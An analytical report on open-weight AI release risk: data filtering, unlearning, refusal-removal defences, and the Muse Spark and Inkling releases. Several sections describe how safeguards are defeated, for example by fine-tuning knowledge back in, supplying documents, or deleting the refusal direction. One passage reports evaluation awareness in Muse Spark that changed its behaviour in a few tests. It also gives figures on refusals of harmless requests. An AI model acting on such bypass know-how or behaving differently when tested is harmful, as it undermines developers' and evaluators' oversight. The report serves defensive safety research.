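Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering pipeline added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training. About 70% of that went into building the classifier, so the percentage should fall for larger models. Experts had already labelled the biology papers, though, and a developer who wanted to filter a different subject would have to pay for that labelling first.

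### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues used on Llama and Qwen. Its questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers therefore used two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. For the second, they gave the model each question without the list of options and checked which of the four answers it gave the highest probability.

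| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Test-taking tricks may explain some of that, but the models may also have learned biology from material the filter missed. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of biology, so the filter had less to prevent than it would in a leading model. For comparison, the largest Llama 3 got 85% of the full set of biology questions right.

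The filters did little harm to general ability, with small differences in both directions. But the separate test of ordinary biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A vaccine researcher would probably notice a larger loss than the tests measured.

A model trained without a subject can also give ordinary users wrong answers about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of small models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One of the filtered models wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer who filters a subject should therefore also train the model to decline questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models that had never seen medical words learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often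 as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests.

### Teaching the model what it missed

To test the safeguard against an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the missing subjects. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The safeguard remained effective throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best safeguards other researchers had added to finished models.

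The filtered models also stayed ignorant of hazardous biology after training on Wikipedia articles, even though the same training quickly undid one of the rival safeguards. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. By contrast, Dombrowski and colleagues broke a Llama model's refusals with harmless examples.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good documents. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and they are only harmless stand-ins. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would need the expertise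 to recognise it, and some of it may never have been published. The researchers had a ready-made collection, so in that respect their attack was easier than a real one would be. It is unknown how much better the attack would work with truly dangerous documents.

As with refusals, one person can undo the safeguard for everyone by reteaching the model and publishing the result. But far fewer people are likely to try. Hobbyists strip refusals because refusals annoy them, and most have no use for a model that knows more about dangerous viruses. Suppose that one downloader in ten million is able and willing to reteach the model and publish it, instead of the one in 10,000 assumed earlier for refusals. The chance that at least one of 100,000 downloaders does so falls from near certainty to about 1%. These inputs are invented. Anyone who does reteach the model is most likely to be innocent, such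 as METR's biology start-up, which would have good documents and a legitimate reason to use them.

### Documents the user supplies

An attacker may not need to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model learns reading comprehension from all of its training data, so removing one subject leaves that ability intact. Anyone who connects a filtered model to a search engine can therefore get round the filter, but only for information the search engine finds.

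O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in this situation, because the person could have used the search engine without it. This is convincing when the person needs a fact from a web page, but less so when a novice has found the right paper and can't follow it, since explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text so that it can't use such text even when a user supplies it. Models with this safeguard mostly failed the questions even when given the summary. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the summaries, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

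The provider of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by leaving hazardous biology out of the weights and keeping it in a database that only vetted scientists can search. The provider of an open model has no such control, because users can give the model any documents they like.

### Repairs to a finished model

Most earlier work tried to remove dangerous knowledge after training, an approach called unlearning. A common method, RMU, turns the model's internal representation of hazardous text into noise while leaving its representation of other text alone. Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes last. In TAR, a method published in 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that those attacks would be less effective.

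The early claims of durability were too optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They also report that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo existing methods. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

*TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in how researchers test these safeguards, because each study chooses its own attacks, threat model and measure of success. It proposes a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. A claim that a safeguard is durable holds only for a stated attacker, so it has to specify what the attacker may change, what data they have, how long they train, and what counts as success.

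In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, or about 16 papers of the average length used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on some 3,000 times as much text.

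The two results probably differ so much because the studies defined success differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word in medical papers. A model can get better at that by learning the papers' vocabulary and style, well before it has learned many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested the model with factual questions. Neither measure shows whether an attacker could use the model to do harm, but the factual questions seem closer to measuring that.

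### Newer defences and the attackers they assume

Glarou and Jaggi's own method combines filtering with reversed training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The method only tripled the number for the smallest model, so it seems to work better as models grow. It damaged the models' knowledge of ordinary biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

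Glarou and Jaggi's attacker fine-tunes the model on medical papers, using the most effective settings they could find. They did not test other kinds of modification, larger models or truly hazardous subjects. They acknowledge that 2.09 million tokens is small in absolute terms. That is roughly 335 papers, and a determined person could collect that many on ordinary medicine in an afternoon.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to misinform the models by adding false documents about hazardous biology to the training data. At best, this made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, and it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

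Gradient sealing is meant to make a finished model hard to fine-tune. Fine-tuning calculates gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) briefly train a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to find the parts that respond most. They then adjust those parts in the real model to bring their gradients close to zero, so later training should hardly change them.

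On a 7-billion-parameter model, biology accuracy after an attack was 34.1% with this defence and 65.4% without it. But the attacker trained for only 150 steps, compared with about 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. The older method RMU did almost as well in the same test, at 34.8%, although Rathi and Radford found that a model treated with RMU starts recovering almost as soon as fine-tuning begins. Because both methods withstood the attack so easily, the test can't show that the new one is much more durable.

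The defence also failed on some models. In tests with facts about invented authors, it gave almost no protection to the largest model, which had 9 billion parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the attacker's best usable result was higher with the defence (86%) than without it (54%).

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability. This reasonably excludes attacks that wreck the model, but a real attacker could use a damaged model for the forbidden subject and an ordinary one for everything else.

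*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a way to protect a model's refusals, rather than its lack of dangerous knowledge. Popular tools for removing refusals find and delete the internal signal that makes a model refuse. The defence adds a strong decoy signal, which the tools delete instead, so the model still refuses. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one processor, plus some time for tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 2%, and that of an automated public tool from 89% to 18%. An attacker who searched for the signal again after each deletion still succeeded 65% of the time.

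This attacker can inspect and edit the weights and knows about the defence, but does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the model from before the defence was added. That describes many hobbyists quite well, but not anyone willing to fine-tune. The assumption that attackers have no earlier copy also limits who can use the method. A developer can add the decoy before a model's first release, but if a hosting site adds it to a model that is already public, attackers can start from the original. Muhamed and colleagues call their method a "cost-raising hardening layer", which seems about right.

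### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, as in parts of biology. Few web pages discuss how particular viruses behave in the laboratory, and a model can write, code and do arithmetic well without having read them. An attacker who wants to train the missing knowledge back into the model would also find it hard to find and judge suitable documents.

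O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. A speculative explanation that fits both sets of results is that a model needs no special facts to write an insult, but may need examples of insults in its training data to recognise and decline them.

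Fraud and persuasion are also poor candidates for data filtering, because a convincing scam message uses the same skills as a convincing business letter. Even if a developer deleted every known scam from the training data, the model could still write a polite email asking someone to confirm their bank details.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify because they draw on both facts and skill. A developer could make a model worse at answering questions about known attacks by filtering out descriptions of them. But finding a new flaw in a program mostly takes a good understanding of code, which is among the main things customers pay for. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained little from extra hacking practice after long training on general computer tasks, which also suggests that hacking depends largely on general skill. Removing security texts would also make the model less useful to people who defend networks.

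Developers should remove sexual images of children from training data, but this protects much less than filtering biology data does, because offenders already have replacements.

Even for a suitable subject, a developer has to find the relevant text in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls reliable labelling at this scale a critical challenge for filtering. It proposes steering dangerous knowledge into chosen weights during training, then deleting those weights before release. Knowledge from text that the labels miss tends to end up in the same weights, and the paper cites an earlier version of the approach that still worked when labels caught only half of the harmful examples. The method tolerates bad labels better than filtering does, but someone still has to decide which subjects count as dangerous.

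### Released models and the frontier

Most leading AI companies do some basic filtering of training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. "Filtering" can also mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filtering for individual harms to the future. Threat modellers shouldn't count that as protection against biological weapons.

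OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most relevant example among strong open models, but its biology filtering had no visible effect on test scores. This might mean that filtering works less well in a larger model, or that OpenAI removed too little. The web browser used in those tests could also have supplied some of what the filter removed. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without an unfiltered version of the same model.

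No such comparison seems to exist for frontier models. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cited the 6.9-billion-parameter models as its example of filtering against biological threats. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has nearly 60 times as many.

Experiments with small models give mixed hints about what would happen. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. When they removed medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, the equivalent reduction in computing power was only about 30-fold.

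As models grow, filtering can leave them further behind unfiltered models without making them harder to teach. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens of medical text to catch up after ordinary filtering, and a model nine times its size needed 0.10 million. If the same pattern held for hazardous biology in a frontier model, filtering would make the released model much safer in ordinary use, but an attacker with the right papers could teach it with about as much text as a small model needs.

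## Meta's Muse Spark: weights withheld, then released

Muse Spark is a frontier model that Meta launched in April 2026 with data filtering and several other safeguards. Meta first kept the model on its own servers, then published the weights of a later version in October. Meta wrote its early safety reports for a service it controlled, so readers can check whether each safeguard still works once anyone can download the model.

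### From closed launch to open weights

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from the Llama family and reported that it would be proprietary, although Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Muse Spark came to power the company's assistant, Meta AI.

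On 9 July Meta made version 1.1 available to outside developers through an API, after a trial with a small group of users. Version 1.2 followed in August. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released version 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 15 October Meta published the weights of version 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open.

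This was in effect a staged release. Meta had six months to see how people used the Muse Spark family on its own service, and about two months with version 1.2 itself. Meta still keeps a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, mentioned security and performance when explaining the company's approach.

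### What "high risk" meant

On the day of the launch, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a new version of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, previously called the Frontier AI Framework. The new framework starts from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways people might bring them about, which Meta calls threat scenarios. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a skilled and well-funded group produces a high-impact weapon. Meta then tests whether the model has the abilities that each scenario requires.

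Meta gives a model one of three risk ratings. A "moderate or lower" model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, and a "high" model could if Meta deployed it. "Critical" covers models that are dangerous even to develop, or that would make a scenario possible in a way no safeguard could prevent. Meta assigns the rating before counting any mitigations. It may deploy a high-risk model only after building and testing mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate.

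In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without mitigations, would materially help someone carry out Meta's chemical and biological scenarios, so it rated the model high in that area. With mitigations, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeated both findings in July. By then Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. The model solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in a test called Cybench on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. It still solved under 1% of the tasks in two harder tests, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15% and 26%. Meta again concluded that its mitigations reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

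### Which mitigations come with the download

At launch, Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals in chemistry and biology to filtered training data, safety training and system-level guardrails (checks that run outside the model). Meta also listed tools that detect and deter people who repeatedly try to misuse the service, and longer-term monitoring of users' behaviour. The table shows some of the evidence for each safeguard and what happens to that safeguard after someone downloads the weights.

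| Mitigation | Evidence | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model knows about as much hazard-related biology as its competitors | Stays, but the model was rated high with it |
| Safety training | Version 1.1 refused 97.7% of requests in a biology test | Stays until someone changes the weights |
| System-level guardrails | Attacks in a cyber misuse test succeeded 8.2% of the time with them and 9.0% without | Lost, unless a deployer builds replacements |
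| Action against repeat misuse, and long-term monitoring | Meta describes them in outline and withholds details | Lost, though a deployer can watch its own customers |

A determined attacker can leave out or train away the other safeguards, but would have to find the missing material to undo the data filter. The filtered model still seems to have substantial biology knowledge. Meta reports that Muse Spark answered 88.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta tested the finished model, so the filtered material was presumably already missing when the company rated the model high. The filter may have removed more dangerous material that the harmless WMDP questions don't cover. To measure the filter's effect, Meta would have to compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data.

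The evidence for safety training is much stronger, though only a second report showed how much of the protection was in the weights. In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests in BioTIER, a biology test, and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents, higher rates than any of the three competitors Meta tested. But Meta ran those tests on the deployed system, so the guardrails may have produced some of the refusals.

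In July, Meta distinguished three configurations: the model without system-level guardrails, the model with them, and a "Helpful" variant that had never had refusal training. Without the guardrails, version 1.1 refused 97.7% of requests in BioTIER and 99.8% in the chemical test. Since these scores almost match the April results for the full system, most of the refusals probably come from the weights. Someone who downloads the model and asks a direct question about a weapon would therefore usually get a refusal.

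The model's safeguards also became harder to get past. In Meta's April tests, an automated attacker that adapted its messages over several turns got past Muse Spark's safeguards 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a test of the same name, the July report gives 0.5% for version 1.1 and 25.2% for the original Muse Spark. Meta had evidently changed the test or its scoring, but the improvement is large whichever figure is used for the original.

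These tests measure only what people can achieve by writing messages to the model. They don't cover changes to the weights, which Meta didn't have to worry about while it held the only copies. Anthropic cheaply removed most of the refusals from a Z.ai model that, like Muse Spark, had refused most harmful requests. Muse Spark's refusals might be harder to remove, but the original model's high refusal rate is no evidence that they are.

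Test results also may not reliably predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark's output showed awareness of being tested more often than that of any other model it had examined. Meta then found an effect on behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities or used in launch decisions. These findings justify some caution about the model's scores for good behaviour, but they don't undermine the high rating, because a model that hid its abilities during tests would be more dangerous than it looked.

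System-level guardrails seem to have added little in the one test where Meta gives comparable figures with and without them. Out of 100 attempts at cyber misuse, they stopped about one that the model alone would have allowed. They may do more in chemistry and biology, where Meta concentrated its mitigations. Meta can also use them to fix weaknesses. Outside testers found a handful of working attacks before the April launch, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI, but it can't fix them in a copy on someone else's computer.

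Monitoring limits how often a person can try, a benefit that tests of single attacks don't measure. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2.8% chance of success, the rate Meta measured for version 1.1 in one cyber misuse test. If Meta suspends an account after five attempts, its owner has about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who makes 100 attempts on a private copy has about a 94% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can open several accounts, but a private copy allows unlimited attempts that nobody else sees.

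A determined malicious user who downloaded version 1.0 or 1.1 and removed the refusals would therefore have faced only the data filter. Meta had rated both models high with that filter in place, so by Meta's reasoning, neither would have been safe to publish without a new safeguard that was hard to remove.

The high rating might even apply to an unaltered copy. In its list of configurations, Meta uses "unmitigated" for the model without system-level guardrails, which still has its trained refusals. It uses the same word when it rates version 1.1 high. If the word means the same thing in both places, Meta considered trained refusals alone insufficient. But the framework bases the threshold on capabilities, and Meta counts refusals among its mitigations, so the rating may refer to the model without refusals. The difference matters mainly for casual misusers, who would use the model as it comes,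 because anyone willing to remove the refusals can do so or download a copy that someone else has stripped.

The framework also requires tighter access controls and security for a high-risk model, to keep anyone from stealing or tampering with its weights. This rule makes sense for a hosted model, but it is hard to see how Meta could follow it and also release a high-risk model openly, since publishing the weights gives everyone what the controls are meant to protect. For a moderate-risk model, the framework lets security depend on how Meta plans to deploy it.

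### The October release

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the computers' combined 1,024. That equipment is expensive for a hobbyist, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could buy it. Seven hosting platforms also offered the model on the day of release, and they can choose to filter requests and keep logs, as Meta does on its own service.

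The announcement covers safety in a few sentences. Meta writes that open weights carry their own considerations, that it therefore gave the model "additional safety post-training", and that results show strong safeguards across the risks it measured. It also says the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The framework Meta used in April and July had a different name. For detailed results, Meta refers readers to the model card and to a full evaluation report that would be "available soon".

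PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the extra training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs alone, "without system guardrails". Meta had therefore recognised that the guardrails would be lost and tried to move some of their protection into the weights. This approach is sensible for casual misusers and for customers of deployers who never install a filter, but it is much weaker against someone who retrains the model.

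Retraining is also one of the main things Meta offers. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced that Meta's TorchTitan software could fine-tune Muse Spark Open, including by reinforcement learning. Most users will have ordinary purposes, such as adapting the model to their company's code. Some may accidentally weaken the model's refusals, even with harmless training examples. In its April framework, Meta presumes that a model with minor modifications keeps the original's risk rating and needs at least equivalent mitigations. Meta can apply that rule to its own products, but it can't make everyone who downloads the weights follow it.

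Meta does not say in the announcement whether it tested Muse Spark Open with its refusals removed or after malicious fine-tuning. It also gives no rating for chemistry and biology before safeguards, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the "high" finding from July still stood and, if not, what had changed.

Both are reasonable things to ask of a developer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning. Meta had already built a tool for part of such a test, the "Helpful" variant of version 1.1, which is close to what an attacker gets by removing refusals. Meta has also rated a smaller open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, whose card puts chemical and biological risk at moderate or lower.

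In its April framework, Meta promised to update a model's safety report promptly if the model moved from closed access to an open release, because that change could materially alter the risk. In October it published the weights while the full evaluation report was still to come, so people would already have copies that Meta couldn't recall by the time anyone could read the report.

### How the model could have met the thresholds

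Capability in the Muse Spark family had been rising. Version 1.1 beat the original on most of the chemical and biological tests for which Meta lists both scores, and PyTorch says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with version 1.3. Muse Spark Open might still have been less capable in chemistry and biology than version 1.1, because Meta built it mainly for coding and a developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. But a fall large enough to change the rating would probably have required a deliberate effort, which Meta would have had good reason to publicise.

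Meta might instead have counted the extra safety training as enough to reduce the risk. Under the April framework, mitigations should suit the way Meta deploys a model. For open weights, that ought to mean they still work after someone has tried to remove them. Meta also commits to assessing how users might enhance a model's capabilities. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* tests one such enhancement, a version that coordinates several agents on one problem, and finds that the risk thresholds stayed the same. This is useful evidence about software that people add around the model, but not about changes to the weights. It also offers little reassurance about chemistry and biology, where the risk rating was already high.

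The release might also have looked acceptable because strong open models were already available. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what it considers the bottlenecks to an attack:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7% | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Biological threats | 50.0% | 56.3% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
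| Carrying out an operation | 92.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 33.0% |

Muse Spark was far ahead of two of the models but roughly level with the best one. Between April and October, other developers published stronger open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so Meta could have argued that its own release would add little.

The April framework largely rules out that argument. Meta decides which outcomes count as catastrophic risks by asking whether people could already cause them without general-purpose AI, so the existence of a rival's model doesn't exclude an outcome. Meta rated Muse Spark high even though one open model had similar scores. The framework it used in October may treat existing models differently.

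The extra safety training seems the most likely of these explanations, because it is the only change that Meta mentions. If so, the case for release is good for people who use the model as published but poor for those prepared to alter it, who were the main reason for the high-risk rating. A small group planning a chemical attack has far more reason than a curious teenager to look for a copy without refusals. Meta could strengthen its case considerably by publishing the chemical and biological results for a version with its refusals removed and for one trained to be as dangerous as possible.

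### The argument for giving it to everyone

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg presents the release of powerful AI as part of the tradition that put supercomputers and the internet in people's pockets. He argues that superintelligence should be distributed widely instead of centralised, so that everyone can direct it to pursue their own interests and improve their lives. He expects this to begin "a new era of personal empowerment", and he wants everyone to have a highly capable personal agent that understands their goals.

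In the October announcement, Meta applies this idea to open weights. It says people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help advance safety research across the field. In its April framework, Meta adds that outsiders can inspect an open model and assess its capabilities, which should improve risk evaluation over time.

These benefits are real, but some don't require published weights. A company can give billions of people an assistant while keeping the model on its own servers, as Meta does with Meta AI. Publishing the weights also lets people use the model independently of Meta, which someone who distrusts large technology companies may value a great deal. But Meta then loses the monitoring it relied on in April and July.

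Zuckerberg's argument is also about AI in general, whereas a threat model has to assess a particular release. Someone could agree with his essay and still want to know whether Muse Spark Open would help a novice make a chemical weapon. Meta itself doesn't apply the principle to every model, since it keeps Muse Wonder closed, possibly for commercial reasons as well as out of caution. Even Muse Spark Open has a licence that limits commercial use.

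*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI published eight months before the release, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The Muse Spark case illustrates the problem, because Meta had no such standard to follow and wrote its own thresholds. Under the April framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk rating, and either can approve its deployment. The company's board oversees the process, and outside experts take part where Meta considers it appropriate, but the framework gives no outsider a veto.

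European law may apply some outside pressure. Constantin points out that the AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models, so a developer can't avoid the Act's duties for such models by publishing the weights. A regulator that found fault with Muse Spark Open could act against Meta and the companies hosting the model, but it would have much more trouble reaching private copies. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, one of the repackaged versions on Hugging Face, comes with instructions for running the model on the user's own machine.

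## Thinking Machines' Inkling: added risk compared with existing open models

Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, argued for releasing its first model, Inkling, by comparing its risk with that of open models people could already download. Meta's April framework had largely ruled out that argument. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Llama's, doesn't forbid harmful uses.

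In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether releasing Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. A company behind the leaders can pass this test much more easily than a leading one, and Thinking Machines did not claim to lead. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, it offered Inkling as a good base for customers to adapt on Tinker, its paid fine-tuning service.

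### What the company tested

Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including by agents with access to tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models in all three.

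Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse, meaning replies that broke the company's written rules for the model.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, which made the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
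- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The evidence also included a fine-tuning study in which Thinking Machines removed Inkling's refusals and found no new uplift. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but that description overstates its scope, since it was narrower than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the overall conclusion but no scores for the weapons or hacking tests, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. On FORTRESS, a safety test that includes adversarial requests, it reports scores of 78.0% for Inkling, 77.6% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, 65.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inkling's result is good for an open model, but the other open models' scores vary so widely that being in line with them is not a demanding standard.

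Thinking Machines also found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that users framed as role-play or asked indirectly. The company considers this normal for an open-weight model and advises deployers to add a classifier such as Llama Guard.

### Marginal risk as a method

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in early 2024, when governments were considering whether to restrict open weights. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies of the dangers of open models often failed to compare those dangers with what people could already do using a search engine or a closed model. They proposed that analysts establish the existing risk and defences before estimating how much risk an open model adds.

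That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that used the same approach. In *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and hacking, NTIA reported that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because someone still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. NTIA found the added risk from hacking unclear, because free hacking tools were already online and criminals might not replace methods that worked. It thought attackers might gain most in the near term from help with phishing and similar tricks.

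As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

The difficult part is choosing the baseline, which is the expected harm without the release. NTIA examined the effect of open models as a group by comparing them with closed models and search engines. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models, so its baseline included earlier open releases.

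The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of added risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 10% chance of completing a harmful task with a search engine, 30% with the best existing open model, and 31% with a new one. The new model adds 21 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only one point compared with the existing open model. Only that one point is due to the new release, because the existing open model already added the other 20.

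The right baseline also depends on the user. A determined malicious user will look for the best model available, so the analyst should compare the new model with that one. An ordinary user gets whichever model an app's developer has chosen. If a company replaces Claude Fable 5, which scored 96.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, with Inkling, its customers may be less safe, even though Inkling is as safe as other open models. They may also get fewer needless refusals, since Claude scored 55.1% on the test's harmless requests and Inkling scored 95.9%.

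The case for the method is strongest when an equally capable model is already free to download, just as easy to run, and no better protected. Withholding another such model then prevents very little harm, because an attacker can use the existing one, and it deprives researchers and companies of something useful. Inkling came fairly close to meeting these conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 63.8%, compared with 71.3% for Kimi K2.6 and 82.7% for GLM-5.2. Command-line work isn't the same as hacking, but the two use similar skills, so someone choosing a model for cyberattacks would have had little reason to prefer Inkling.

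### "Important but not sufficient"

Thinking Machines considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability. A model that is no more capable than existing models can still make harmful abilities available to more people. The company therefore also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, customisability or accessibility would make such abilities meaningfully easier to use.

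Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text. Its image skills probably added little risk, because Kimi K2.6 scored higher on the main image test in the model card (79.0% against 73.5%). Its audio skills may have added more, but the card lists no audio scores for any other open model. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the only other open model with audio results is Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, which scored 30.4% on one test, against 54.9% for Inkling-Small. Better audio comprehension might help someone search hours of intercepted calls, but it wouldn't help them fake a voice, because both Inkling models produce only text.

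Customisation is harder to assess in advance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the weights were published so that people could make the model their own. NTIA cites a warning from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that users may put back a dangerous ability that a developer left out of a model. The Center's example was Evo, an AI model used in biology, which someone fine-tuned on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after its release. A study that only removes refusals doesn't test whether users can restore missing abilities.

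Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which means several data-centre processors. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and can run on one. On a general index of ability, Inkling scored 41 and Inkling-Small scored 40. In 15 days, Thinking Machines had cut the memory needed for roughly the same ability by more than two-thirds, a change that test scores alone would not show.

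### Staged release and the Inkling 2 models

Thinking Machines proposes to make later releases safer through staged release, in which access widens from a few users on its own servers, to a public service, and eventually to published weights. For open weights, according to *Staged release*, the term used to mean publishing a weaker version of a model before the full one.

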